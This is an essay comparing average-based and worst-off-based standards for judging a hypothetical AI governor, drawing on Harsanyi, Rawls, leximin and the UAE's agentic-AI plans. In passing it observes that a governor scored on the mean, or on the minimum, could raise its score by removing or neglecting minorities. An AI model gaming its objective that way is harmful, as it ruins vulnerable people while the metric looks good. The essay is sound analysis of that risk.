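# Population averages versus the worst-off in judging whether an AI governor serves everyone

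## An AI governor, its indicators and what an average leaves out

An AI governor is a hypothetical AI system that sets and carries out policy for a whole society. It would set tax rates, divide up public spending, run services and revise all of this as results came in. No such system exists in 2026, but people who write about the idea soon have to ask how those living under it, or observers outside it, could tell whether it governs well. The most obvious way is to look at indicators, which are numbers computed from records or surveys to represent conditions of life such as income, lifespan or happiness. An aggregate indicator is one number for a whole population, usually a mean or a total. People disagree about how much can be concluded from such numbers, because an average can rise while the governor neglects or mistreats a small part of the population.

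In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), Berdoz and Wattenhofer of ETH Zürich describe an "autonomous government" that takes over decisions a parliament now makes. They argue that a small group of representatives cannot absorb the economic data and the pleas of millions of people, and so makes educated guesses. A machine could use all of that information, provided that people could verify its objective. In their model, the system looks at the current state of society, predicts where each available action would lead, and picks the action with the highest expected welfare, giving less weight to later years. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports an experiment with a toy version, in which language models act as a "sovereign" that distributes welfare within a community.

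An AI governor's reasoning would probably be hard to follow, which makes it attractive to judge the governor by results such as incomes and deaths, which are much easier to count. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) distinguishes two sources of this opacity, complexity and secrecy. Experts as well as lay people often cannot follow the statistical inference inside a modern model, and companies withhold model internals, data and prompts as trade secrets. Berdoz and Wattenhofer remark that, to their knowledge, every existing measure of AI alignment works after the fact, in that people deem a system aligned as long as it does not misbehave. They consider that too weak for government, where a single bad action could outweigh all the benefits, and they want assurance in advance. But such assurance requires a statement of what the system should maximise, so someone must still choose between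 an average and some other measure.

People also reward human leaders for economic growth, which Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, describe as a natural response when constituents cannot observe a leader's abilities or assess the quality of their actions. They estimated how much individual leaders had contributed to growth since 1950. Of some 650 leaders with at least three years in office, they could distinguish the contribution of only about 45 from zero. Average growth during a leader's time in office was a worse guide to that leader's contribution than assuming that every leader had no effect, because luck and lasting features of the country outweigh the leader's contribution.

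A broader set of indicators might do better. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) combines indicators of health, education, other public goods and careful decision-making into one score for a government's long-term benevolence, since its real priorities are hard to observe. Democracies score higher on average, by more than 0.85 of a standard deviation in every decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the high scorers for 2010–2019 include Bhutan, Singapore and Uruguay. One score per country cannot show how any of these governments treated a particular group.

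### The plan in the United Arab Emirates

The question already arises today, though current AI systems have far less power than an AI governor would. On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that within two years it would move half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which is software that carries out chains of tasks and makes decisions with little supervision. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, speed in implementing it, understanding of the new technology and mastery of AI tools.

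In November the Cabinet approved a strategy with more numerical targets. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, lists them as training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time government operations take by at least 50 per cent, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. None of these measures how residents fare, and the report gives no target for any particular group of residents.

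It would be unfair to read much into that, because these are management targets for a technology programme, and the Dubai Media Office also mentions continuous "performance and impact assessment" before any wider rollout, which could well cover particular groups. Still, a programme could meet such a target and fail some people. Suppose officials measure the time target as an average, and 99 per cent of applications take 40 per cent of the time they used to take, while the remaining 1 per cent, from people with unusual papers or families, take five times as long as before. The average falls by about 55 per cent, and the programme meets its target. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC, who calls bias a particular concern in a population with many languages and cultures and wants the models in use to be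 audited continuously.

The Emirati agents are not an AI governor, because humans set the policy. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge, says in Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* that agentic AI "does not replace people".

### One society, two questions

An outside judge may want to know both whether people do well on the whole and whether the governor treats anyone badly. The answer to either question can be good while the other is bad, and an invented society can illustrate how much the two answers differ.

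Take one million people, each at wellbeing 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI governor takes over. Some years later 990,000 of them stand at 70 and the other 10,000 stand at 10. Assume for now that the governor caused both changes, that the measurements are perfect, and that a score of 10 means the same for one person as for another. Real statistics grant none of these things. The new mean is

(990,000 × 70 + 10,000 × 10) / 1,000,000 = 69.4

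so the headline figure has gone up by 9.4 points while 10,000 people have fallen from 60 to 10. Had those 10,000 risen to 70 with everybody else, the mean would be 70. Their ruin therefore costs the mean 0.6 points. (Had they merely stayed at 60 the mean would be 69.9, and by that comparison the cost is 0.5.)

In general, if a share p of the population loses d points each, the mean falls by p × d. In a population of N people, the total falls by p × N × d, and dividing by N gives p × d. For the example society, with d fixed at 60 (the gap between 70 and 10), the rule gives the following results.

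| People harmed | Share of population (p) | Fall in the mean (p × 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06 points |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.006 points |

However cruelly 1 per cent of the population is treated, the mean on a 100-point scale can fall by at most 1 point, because nobody can lose more than 100. The same holds for other averages. If 1 per cent of people die 40 years earlier than they otherwise would, life expectancy drops by only 0.4 years, which a modest improvement in everyone else's health would offset.

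If each victim loses 50 points and everyone else gains 10, the mean still rises unless the victims make up at least one sixth of the population. In the example society, nearly 167,000 people could fall to 10 before the mean dropped back to 60.

Lifting the 10,000 from 10 to 70 would raise the mean by 0.6 points, and so would giving each of the other 990,000 people about 0.61 points more. A governor that aimed only to raise the mean would therefore help the 10,000 only if doing so took fewer resources than helping everyone else.

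### Who the few may be

The mean can most easily hide harm to minorities. A group that differs from the rest in language, religion, ethnicity or disability may make up only a few per cent of the population, and a policy often harms only part of it, such as members who depend on one benefit. Harm to a larger minority moves the mean further, but gains for everyone else can still outweigh it. If a tenth of the example society fell to 10 and the rest rose to 70, the mean would be 64, still higher than at the start.

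Dissenters are also few because open opposition is risky. A governor that punishes those few may frighten others into silence. If it does, effective repression keeps the number of people who suffer directly low.

Some people barely appear in official records, such as migrants without papers, people who sleep rough and people who move too often for any register to keep up. They may be few, or they may only seem few because censuses and surveys miss them, and anyone missed adds nothing to p in the published figures. Forecasts can also go wrong for them. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) discusses simulated societies made of language-model agents, which some researchers hope to use to try out policies in advance. It warns that these simulations can misrepresent the populations they model, and its first precondition is that nobody treat simulations of marginalised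 populations as neutral technical outputs. An AI governor that planned with such a simulation could misjudge these people before any policy took effect.

The 10,000 in the example could belong to any of these groups, or to several. Which groups they belong to doesn't change the arithmetic, but it probably affects how likely anyone is to notice.

### From a distribution to a score

The mean leaves out the distribution, which is how many people stand at each level. In the example society, 990,000 people stand at 70 and 10,000 at 10. Many distributions can have the same mean. If everyone stood at 69.4, the mean would be the same but nobody would be in ruins.

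To rank whole societies, though, a judge or a machine needs some way of getting from a distribution to a verdict. A social welfare function is a rule that does this: it takes everyone's wellbeing and returns one score, and the society with the higher score counts as better. The mean is one such function among many. Berdoz and Wattenhofer work with a whole family of them, the power means:

W = ((1/N) × (u₁^q + u₂^q + … + u_N^q))^(1/q)

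Here N is the number of people, u₁ is the wellbeing of the first person and so on, and q is a number that somebody has to choose. When q = 1, W is the plain mean. As q gets smaller, low scores pull W down more, and as q approaches minus infinity, W approaches the wellbeing of the worst-off person.

The example society's mean has risen from 60 to 69.4, but its minimum has fallen from 60 to 10. Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an AI agent as aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected future welfare, as measured by W. Suppose the governor could only leave everyone at 60 or bring about the later state. An aligned governor would choose the later state if q = 1, ruining the 10,000, and would leave everyone at 60 if q is minus infinity. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proof that near-optimal policies can exist applies to finite values of q, so it covers the mean but not the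 pure minimum.

In their account, q depends mostly on how far one person's wellbeing can be measured and compared with another's, and is not a matter of taste. Taking a mean requires comparing the size of one person's gain with that of another's loss, whereas finding the minimum requires comparing levels of wellbeing to see who is worse off. The example assumes that both comparisons are possible, so the moral disagreement remains.

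### The views and the facts on which they part

Defenders of the average like it because it counts everybody's gains and losses equally. Others would rank societies by how the worst-off fare, a rule known as maximin, and by that rule the governor in the example has done terribly. A third approach counts everyone but gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off, an idea close to the one behind several inequality statistics. More practical proposals compare groups and set minimums that nobody should fall below. Some people doubt that any outcome statistic can show that a government serves everyone. One reason, from Abiri, is that even a "perfectly benevolent AI" could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also ask by what right it decides and how they can challenge it.

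Much of this disagreement is about values, and more data will not end it. But some of it depends on how often good totals have hidden grave harm, which is a factual question. If that almost never happens, the average is a decent warning sign, and the objections to it matter less in practice than in theory.

Measures that look at the bottom of the distribution depend far more than the average does on whether anyone can find the victims who are missing from the data. If the 10,000 are left out of the example society's records, the mean is wrong by 0.6 points and the minimum by 60.

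The remaining factual question is what AI systems do to minorities when they pursue an average. Under human governments, averages are mostly a by-product of many decisions made for different reasons. An AI governor might try to maximise the average directly, and a measure that describes a society tolerably well could be a poor target.

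## The case for judging by averages

Utilitarianism is the view that one state of society is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. As long as the number of people stays the same, the state with the highest total also has the highest average, as the economist John Harsanyi points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), so a utilitarian can judge a governor by either. If the number changes, the total and the average can move in opposite directions. Suppose the 10,000 people at 10 in the example society of one million died or left the country. The mean would rise from 69.4 to 70 while the total fell from 69.4 to 69.3 million points, so a governor scored only on the mean would benefit from getting rid of them.

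Utilitarians long took it for granted that people's welfare should be added up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism without defending this part of it. Harsanyi defended it in papers from 1953 and 1955, and his arguments are probably still the best reason to think that an average is more than a convenience.

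### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's 1953 argument starts from the idea that someone who judges a society impartially should ignore their own place in it. He models this as not knowing that place, so his observer has an equal chance of landing in each position. William Vickrey had sketched a similar argument in 1945, but Vickrey's observer keeps their own tastes, as Mongin explains in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001). Harsanyi's observer takes on the tastes of whoever they turn out to be, and so values each life as the person living it does.

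The observer now faces a gamble. By the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the sum of the possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. With N people and a 1/N chance of being each of them,

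expected utility = (1/N) × u₁ + (1/N) × u₂ + … + (1/N) × u_N

which is the population's mean utility. The observer therefore picks the society with the highest average.

In the example society, the observer compares a guaranteed 60 with a 99 per cent chance of 70 and a 1 per cent chance of 10. If utility equals wellbeing, the gamble is worth 69.4 and the observer takes it. People accept such risks for themselves, for instance when they choose an operation that usually helps but occasionally causes serious injury.

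Mongin finds gaps in two steps of the argument, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances. He thinks the second is easier to attack. Someone who knows nothing about their position has no obvious reason to give every position the same probability. A defender can answer that unequal probabilities would favour somebody. But that answer assumes that everyone deserves equal treatment, and Mongin thinks the argument loses much of its interest if it has to assume this. The philosopher John Rawls did not let the observer use probabilities and arrived at maximin, which Harsanyi attacked.

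Some evidence also suggests that people treat a risk to themselves differently from a distribution among others. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) reports a questionnaire experiment that gave respondents both kinds of choice and found systematic differences in how they ranked them, whatever their cultural background. Harsanyi's claim is about how an impartial person ought to judge, so this finding doesn't refute it, but it makes his observer harder to present as a description of what people already believe.

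### Unanimity and risk

By the 1950s many economists had given up on social welfare as a sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens with the alternative that Abram Bergson had proposed, a social welfare function whose form each person chooses according to their own values. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem leaves much less freedom than that. It has three premises, here in the version that Greaves sets out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*:

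1. The overall ranking, of what is better and worse for society as a whole, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This ranking covers gambles as well as certain outcomes.
2. Each person's ranking, of what is better and worse for that person, obeys the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

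The axioms require the ranking to cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. They also require that mixing the same third option into two gambles never changes which is better, and that no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

A simplified version of the proof by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk makes it fairly easy to see where the addition comes from. Suppose a governor can give Ann a benefit, Bob a benefit, both or neither. It could toss a coin and give both of them the benefit on heads and neither on tails. Or it could give it to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails. Each of them has a 50 per cent chance either way, so the two gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, and by the third premise they are equally good overall. Write V for the overall value of an outcome. By the first premise,

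½ V(both) + ½ V(neither) = ½ V(Ann only) + ½ V(Bob only)

Set V(neither) to zero, double both sides, and the value of benefiting both is the value of benefiting Ann plus the value of benefiting Bob. When only Ann's situation varies, the overall ranking has to follow hers, so her part of the sum is her utility multiplied by some positive weight. The same goes for Bob and for any number of other people:

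W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_N u_N

Someone who values equality for its own sake will object to calling the two coin-toss gambles equally good, because the first always leaves Ann and Bob equal and the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Greaves accepts that believing in the intrinsic value of equality is a principled reason to reject the third premise. Harsanyi's defenders can ask whom the first gamble is better for, since it isn't better for Ann or for Bob.

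In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the first premise instead. If two patients equally need the only dose of a drug, tossing a coin seems better than handing it to one of them. Expected utility theory gives both procedures the same value, because the outcomes are equally good.

The three premises do not require equal weights. A governor could satisfy all three while giving each member of a minority a tenth of the weight it gives anyone else. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, the economist John Weymark therefore describes Harsanyi's results as support for "weighted utilitarian" rules. To rule out unequal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing.

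### Is it a sum of wellbeing?

The utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles. A person's best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. An outcome in between has utility p if getting it for certain is exactly as good for that person as a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities need not measure how well off anyone is, and Weymark developed the objection.

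The gap matters because a different relationship between utility and wellbeing gives a different moral view. Suppose utility is the square root of wellbeing. Two people at 5 have a combined utility of about 4.5, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have about 3.2, although total wellbeing is 10 in both cases. Adding up such utilities gives more weight to gains for people who have little, which is prioritarianism. The theorem is equally compatible with prioritarianism, and it leads to utilitarianism only if utility rises in a straight line with wellbeing. But then a gamble with even odds of doubling a person's wellbeing or reducing it to zero would be as good for them as keeping what they have, which the philosopher John Broome calls implausible at first sight.

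Harsanyi never really accepted the objection. He replied that Sen would choose the same policies as a utilitarian while refusing the name, and called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks the two may have disagreed about what gives a word its meaning. Sen relied on introspection to tell how large a gap in wellbeing is, whereas Harsanyi perhaps accepted only what choices could reveal. She suggests that before decision theory, the word "wellbeing" didn't single out one of several possible numerical scales. If so, Harsanyi was free to fix the scale using gambles, and the disagreement is mostly about words.

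In the newest contribution, *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2025) challenges Harsanyi by constructing a different measure of individual welfare, on which Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi implicitly assumed that society is neutral towards risks to welfare, whatever its members' attitudes to those risks.

Even if Greaves is right, the survey answers that someone wants to average may not be on Harsanyi's scale. On that scale, a fall from 60 to 10 is five times as large as a rise from 60 to 70 only if a guaranteed 60 is exactly as good for a person as a gamble with a five-in-six chance of 70 and a one-in-six chance of 10. If 10 means ruin, most people would probably refuse that gamble, and then the survey numbers are not the ones that the theorem adds up.

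For the example society, a moderate curve such as the square root changes little. The later state is then as good as one in which everyone is at about 69.1, still far above 60. Only a much sharper curve would reverse the judgment.

### Why average income is the wrong average

Critics of averages often have national income per head in mind, but that isn't what a utilitarian measures. Extra money does less for people the more they already have, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A common assumption is that utility rises with the logarithm of income:

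u = ln(y), so that one more dollar adds about 1/y

If doubling an income adds the same amount of utility at any level, an extra dollar is worth fifty times as much to someone on $1,000 a year as to someone on $50,000.

Suppose everyone in a country earns $50,000, and a policy raises the incomes of 99 per cent of them by 1 per cent and cuts those of the rest to $1,000. Average income rises by $5, but average utility falls by as much as if everyone had lost about 2.9 per cent of their income. A utilitarian would therefore condemn a policy that an economist looking only at income per head would report as slight growth.

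If everyone also gets the same utility from the same income, equal incomes produce the highest total, as Mongin notes of Vickrey's version. But Sen pointed out in the 1970s that a disabled person may get less wellbeing from a given income than others do, so a governor maximising the sum could give that person less money. If such a person gets half as much wellbeing from any proportional rise in income, the logarithmic formula assigns them half the income that each other person gets.

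None of this makes the verdict on the example society less harsh, because its 0 to 100 scale measures wellbeing, which already accounts for the diminishing value of money.

### Estimating a mean

A mean is easy to estimate from a random sample. With n people, its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. In the example society σ is about 6, so a survey of 1,000 people would usually come within 0.4 points of the true mean. The minimum is much harder to estimate. If only 100 people in the million scored 10, such a survey would miss all of them about nine times out of ten. It would then put the minimum at 70, while still getting the mean almost exactly right.

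However, the survey gets the mean right in that case only because the 100 hardly affect it. Real populations also vary more than the example does. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for 1,000 people would be about 1.2 points, twice the drop in the mean caused by the ruin of the 10,000.

A mean also gives each person the same weight, 1/N, which limits what any group can gain from exaggeration. If 1 per cent of the population report themselves 20 points worse off than they are, the mean falls by 0.2. A measure that looks only at the worst-off group could fall by the full 20, so every group has a reason to claim to be the worst off, and a governor has to decide whom to believe. That seems an advantage of the mean, although it does not protect against a majority that exaggerates its own gains.

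Any average depends on comparing people's gains and losses, and Harsanyi thought economists had exaggerated how hard this is for ordinary pleasures and calamities. He argued that we estimate another person's utility from their circumstances and what we know of their character, and that these estimates can be wrong without being meaningless. But he expected significant errors about people whose cultural and social backgrounds differ greatly from our own. For an AI governor, those people would often be members of minorities.

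### Separate persons

Rawls's best-known objection, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can reasonably accept pain at the dentist's today for comfort next year, because the same person gets the comfort. He argued that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as if its members were one person. But in a society, one person may bear the loss while another gets the gain, and then nobody has compensated the first.

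The objection also applies to the impartial observer. Someone who accepts a 1 per cent risk of landing at 10 gets a 99 per cent chance of 70 in return. The actual 10,000 got no such chance if the governor picked them out because of their language or opinions.

Utilitarians reply that they count every person equally. Bentham's rule, as Mill reported it, was that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. Harsanyi's third premise likewise excludes any interests of a state beyond those of its members. On this view, the critic fails to take some people seriously, because the 990,000 are separate persons too, and refusing them a gain for the sake of others also burdens them. Governments can hardly avoid such trade-offs, since even a road that saves most travellers an hour will eventually kill somebody.

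The reply rebuts the charge that utilitarians overlook the victims, but it leaves the victims uncompensated. A governor can count a person's loss at full value and still inflict it. Whether that wrongs the person depends on whether individuals can have complaints that no total gain to others outweighs, which utilitarians deny.

### The verdict on the example society

The governor has done very well by the average. The 10,000 lost 50 points each, or 500,000 in all, and the other 990,000 gained 10 each, or 9.9 million in all, so society gained almost 20 points for every point lost.

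A utilitarian can still object to that outcome, because the governor may have been able to bring everyone to 70. Since resources usually do more good for people who have little, rescuing the 10,000 may well be among the most efficient ways to raise the average further. If the rest of the population feared being next, their scores would also fall, perhaps by enough to wipe out the gain.

These are good answers where the facts support them. But the 10,000 may be expensive to help, for instance because they are hard to reach. And if they are dissenters, everyone who keeps quiet may still feel quite safe. In such cases a consistent utilitarian has to say that the governor was right to leave them at 10.

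By the same reasoning, much smaller benefits would justify the same 10,000 ruined lives. The 990,000 would each have to gain only slightly more than half a point to outweigh the loss of 500,000 points, so a rise from 60 to 60.6 would be enough. It also would not matter in itself whether the governor had persecuted the 10,000 or failed to prevent a disease, if the points came out the same. Some utilitarians accept all of this and consider the discomfort a poor guide when the numbers are so large.

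## The case for judging by the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) argues that making a few people worse off so that others can prosper may be expedient but cannot be just. He proposes two principles for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, markets and property law. The first gives everyone the same basic rights and liberties. The best-known part of the second, the difference principle, allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular. Higher pay for surgeons is acceptable, for instance, if it attracts enough good surgeons to leave the poorest better off than they would be under equal pay.

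The first principle takes priority, so a government may not sacrifice anyone's basic liberties for economic growth. If the AI governor put the 10,000 people in the example society at 10 by jailing them for their opinions, Rawls would condemn it under the first principle, regardless of incomes. The difference principle matters more if the 10,000 have kept their rights but lost their livelihoods.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

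Rawls argues that people would choose these principles behind a "veil of ignorance". They would know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, generation, idea of a good life or attitude to risk. Nobody could then tailor a principle to suit themselves. Harsanyi's observer assumes an equal chance of being anyone, but the people in Rawls's version have no evidence for any probabilities and don't use them. He thinks they would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible.

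Such caution would be silly in most decisions, but Rawls names three conditions under which it is reasonable: the choosers have no good basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept. The example society meets these conditions fairly well if 60 is already a decent life, because ten more points would be pleasant but not vital, and hardly anyone could accept a life at 10. If life at the guaranteed minimum were miserable, the second condition would fail.

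He also points out that the agreement is permanent, so people should not agree to terms they might not be able to live with. Anyone who turned out to be among the 10,000 would have to keep supporting institutions that had ruined them for the benefit of others. The better-off may also get less under the difference principle than they could have had, but they are still better off than everyone else.

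The word "maximin" covers both a rule for making choices under uncertainty and a standard of fair distribution. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls these "two very different things" and sets out to defend the standard without relying on the rule. So someone can reject extreme caution in their own decisions and still hold that a society should be judged by its worst-off. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) likewise argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake in decision theory. On this reading, Harsanyi uses equal probabilities to express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls leaves probabilities out to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality.

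### Who counts as worst-off

Rawls identifies the worst-off by comparing social positions, each represented by a typical occupant, according to their share of primary goods. These are things people want whatever else they want, and his list includes rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Happiness isn't on the list, so a pauper is among the least advantaged, and a millionaire is not, even if the pauper is happier. This makes the standard easier to apply, since officials can observe incomes and legal rights much better than states of mind.

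Rawls suggests two ways of picking out the least advantaged:

- Choose a position, such as that of the unskilled worker, and include everyone with about the income and wealth of people in that position, or less.
- Include everyone with less than half the median income and wealth.

He admits that any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In either case he averages over the group, and that brings back some of the trouble with averages. Let the points in the example society stand for primary goods, and suppose that the 10,000 belong to a class of 100,000 unskilled workers whose other 90,000 members have risen to 70. The class average is then

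(90,000 × 70 + 10,000 × 10) / 100,000 = 64

which is higher than the 60 they started from, so the governor passes. It would fail only if the class had fewer than 60,000 members. By the other test, the cut-off is 35 (half the median of 70), the 10,000 make up the whole group, and the governor fails badly. The verdict depends entirely on where somebody draws the line around the group.

Measuring only primary goods also overlooks some of the people most at risk of neglect. Rawls assumed for simplicity that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range. Sen's point that disabled people may get less out of the same income therefore counts against Rawls too, because a governor judged on primary goods alone could neglect them and still be rated well.

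### Maximin and leximin

Economists usually drop the social positions and apply the idea to individuals. Maximin then ranks societies by

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, u_N)

where u₁ is the first person's wellbeing and so on. The governor has taken this score from 60 to 10, so it has failed, and nothing it did for the other 990,000 counts in its favour. (Engineers use the same rule when they train an AI model to do as well as possible for the group it serves least well.)

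The minimum shows how badly off the worst-off are but not how many people are at that level. A society scores 10 whether one person or half a million people are at the lowest level of 10. Leximin partly fixes this by breaking ties. It sorts each society's wellbeing levels from lowest to highest, giving x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍N₎ for society x, and likewise for society y. Society x is better than y if x₍k₎ > y₍k₎ at the first place k where the two lists differ. Shenoy and Martin describe Rawls's own version, which compares representative positions in the same order, from worst-off to best-off.

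| Society of one million | Mean | Minimum | Rank by mean | Rank by maximin | Rank by leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 60 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone at 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One person at 10, the rest at 70 | almost 70 | 10 | 1 | tied for 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 at 10, the rest at 70 | 69.4 | 10 | 2 | tied for 3 | 4 |

Few people would want to defend the second row. Both rules rank a society where everyone is nearly ruined above one where a single person is slightly worse off than that and everyone else flourishes.

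Both rules depend only on who is worse off than whom, so they rank societies the same way if everyone's wellbeing is replaced with its square root, or with any other measure that keeps people in the same order. The dispute about whether Harsanyi's utilities measure wellbeing therefore does not arise for these rules.

But a governor scored on the minimum would also benefit from getting rid of the 10,000 people at the bottom. Its score would rise from 10 to 70, 100 times the gain for a governor scored on the mean.

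### Hammond equity

The economist Peter Hammond showed in the 1970s which moral assumption leads to leximin. Take two people, i and j, and two states of society, x and y, between which nobody else's wellbeing differs. Hammond equity requires that

if yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ, then x is at least as good as y.

When we move from y to x, the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses, but the worse-off person is still worse off than the other. Under the condition, this change is acceptable no matter how small the gain or how large the loss.

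Two further conditions are much less controversial. The first is that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. The second is that swapping who has which level of wellbeing makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies both of these conditions and Hammond equity. Anyone who rejects leximin must therefore give up one of the three, and most critics give up Hammond equity.

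Suppose one person is at 10 and 999,999 others are at 70. Under Hammond equity, raising the one person by a millionth of a point while dropping one of the others from 70 to 20 makes things no worse. Repeating this for each of the others leaves the one person just below 11 and everyone else at 20. Nearly a million people have each lost 50 points so that one could gain almost one point, yet Hammond equity still implies that the result is at least as good as the starting point.

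A defender can answer that claims belong to individuals and should be compared one at a time. Someone at 20 who complains about the change is still better off than the person at 11, and a million weaker complaints do not add up to a stronger one. I suspect most people find this convincing when the loss is a luxury, but not when it is most of what makes a life good. Giving the worse-off extra weight, but not absolute priority, normally avoids the result.

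Leximin can also reject a risk that everybody wants to take. Suppose each person in the example society, starting from 60, would accept a 99 per cent chance of 70 and a 1 per cent chance of 10. If a million people take that gamble independently, it is practically certain that some will end up at 10. Leximin therefore forbids the gamble, although each person expects to gain and nobody has been singled out. This violates the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem, that whatever is better in prospect for each person is better overall.

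### Harsanyi's counterexamples

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) begins with someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst cases, so it forbids the flight however small the risk. The same rule would forbid anyone from ever crossing a street. Harsanyi adds that anyone who chooses this way acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, and he sees no rational ground for assuming that one is nearly certain to be among the worst-off in society.

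This is an objection to maximin as a rule for making choices, which Rawls's 1974 paper no longer uses as the basis for his standard of fairness. The medical examples are more relevant because they concern distribution.

In the best-known example, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give B a few more months. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle would give the drug to B, who is less fortunate, while utilitarians and common sense would give it to A.

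I don't think Harsanyi's example works as well as he supposed. Whoever goes without the drug dies now. If dying now is equally bad for both patients, the worst outcome is the same either way, so leximin compares the second-worst outcomes. A's recovery is better than B's few months, so leximin also favors giving the drug to A. Harsanyi gets his result by asking who was worse off before treatment, whereas leximin, as economists define it, compares the outcomes of treatment.

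His next two cases avoid this problem. In one, society can spend an indivisible surplus either on advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician who longs for it, or on training that would barely help a severely disabled person. In the other, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve a disabled person's condition, but paying for it would deprive some of the most talented people of all higher education. In both cases, the disabled person remains the worst-off either way, so the difference principle puts that person first, however little they gain and however much the others lose.

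According to Harsanyi, Rawls thought such results followed from Kant's principle that nobody should be treated merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that denying someone a resource they had no prior right to does not use them as a means. If it did, sacrificing one person's urgent need to meet another's trivial one would surely be worse.

Rawls answered the counterexamples by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients or a university how to treat students. Harsanyi found this answer "singularly inept", because each example can be enlarged. A country has to decide whether scarce medical staff should first treat the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi asked whether morality changed at some number of people.

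That reads Rawls a little unfairly. His principles apply to the basic institutions of a society, so he probably meant to distinguish cases by subject as well as size. Since health is not on his list of social primary goods, the difference principle doesn't settle how to ration antibiotics at any scale. But this defence makes the principle less useful for judging an AI governor, which would write the constitution-like rules and also run the hospitals. A principle that covers only the rules would leave much of what the governor did unjudged.

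Harsanyi also argues that if technology will make later generations richer anyway, the difference principle would forbid any net investment, because it would take from the poorer and give to the richer. Rawls saw this problem and assumed that the people behind the veil care about their descendants, which Harsanyi calls ad hoc. Utilitarianism can instead require too much saving. By Frank Ramsey's 1928 calculations, a country can easily be required to save more than half its income, though Harsanyi thinks more realistic assumptions about what future people would gain bring the figure down.

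In most ordinary situations the two views recommend similar policies, as Harsanyi says. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that Rawls's position does not differ sharply from a utilitarianism that makes modest assumptions about what we can know of other people's utility. Harsanyi recommends maximin as an approximation for work on taxes and incomes, because it needs less detailed comparison between people. But the two views disagree when help for the worst-off is expensive and achieves little, and a governor with a limited budget would face such cases regularly.

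### What people choose for an AI assistant

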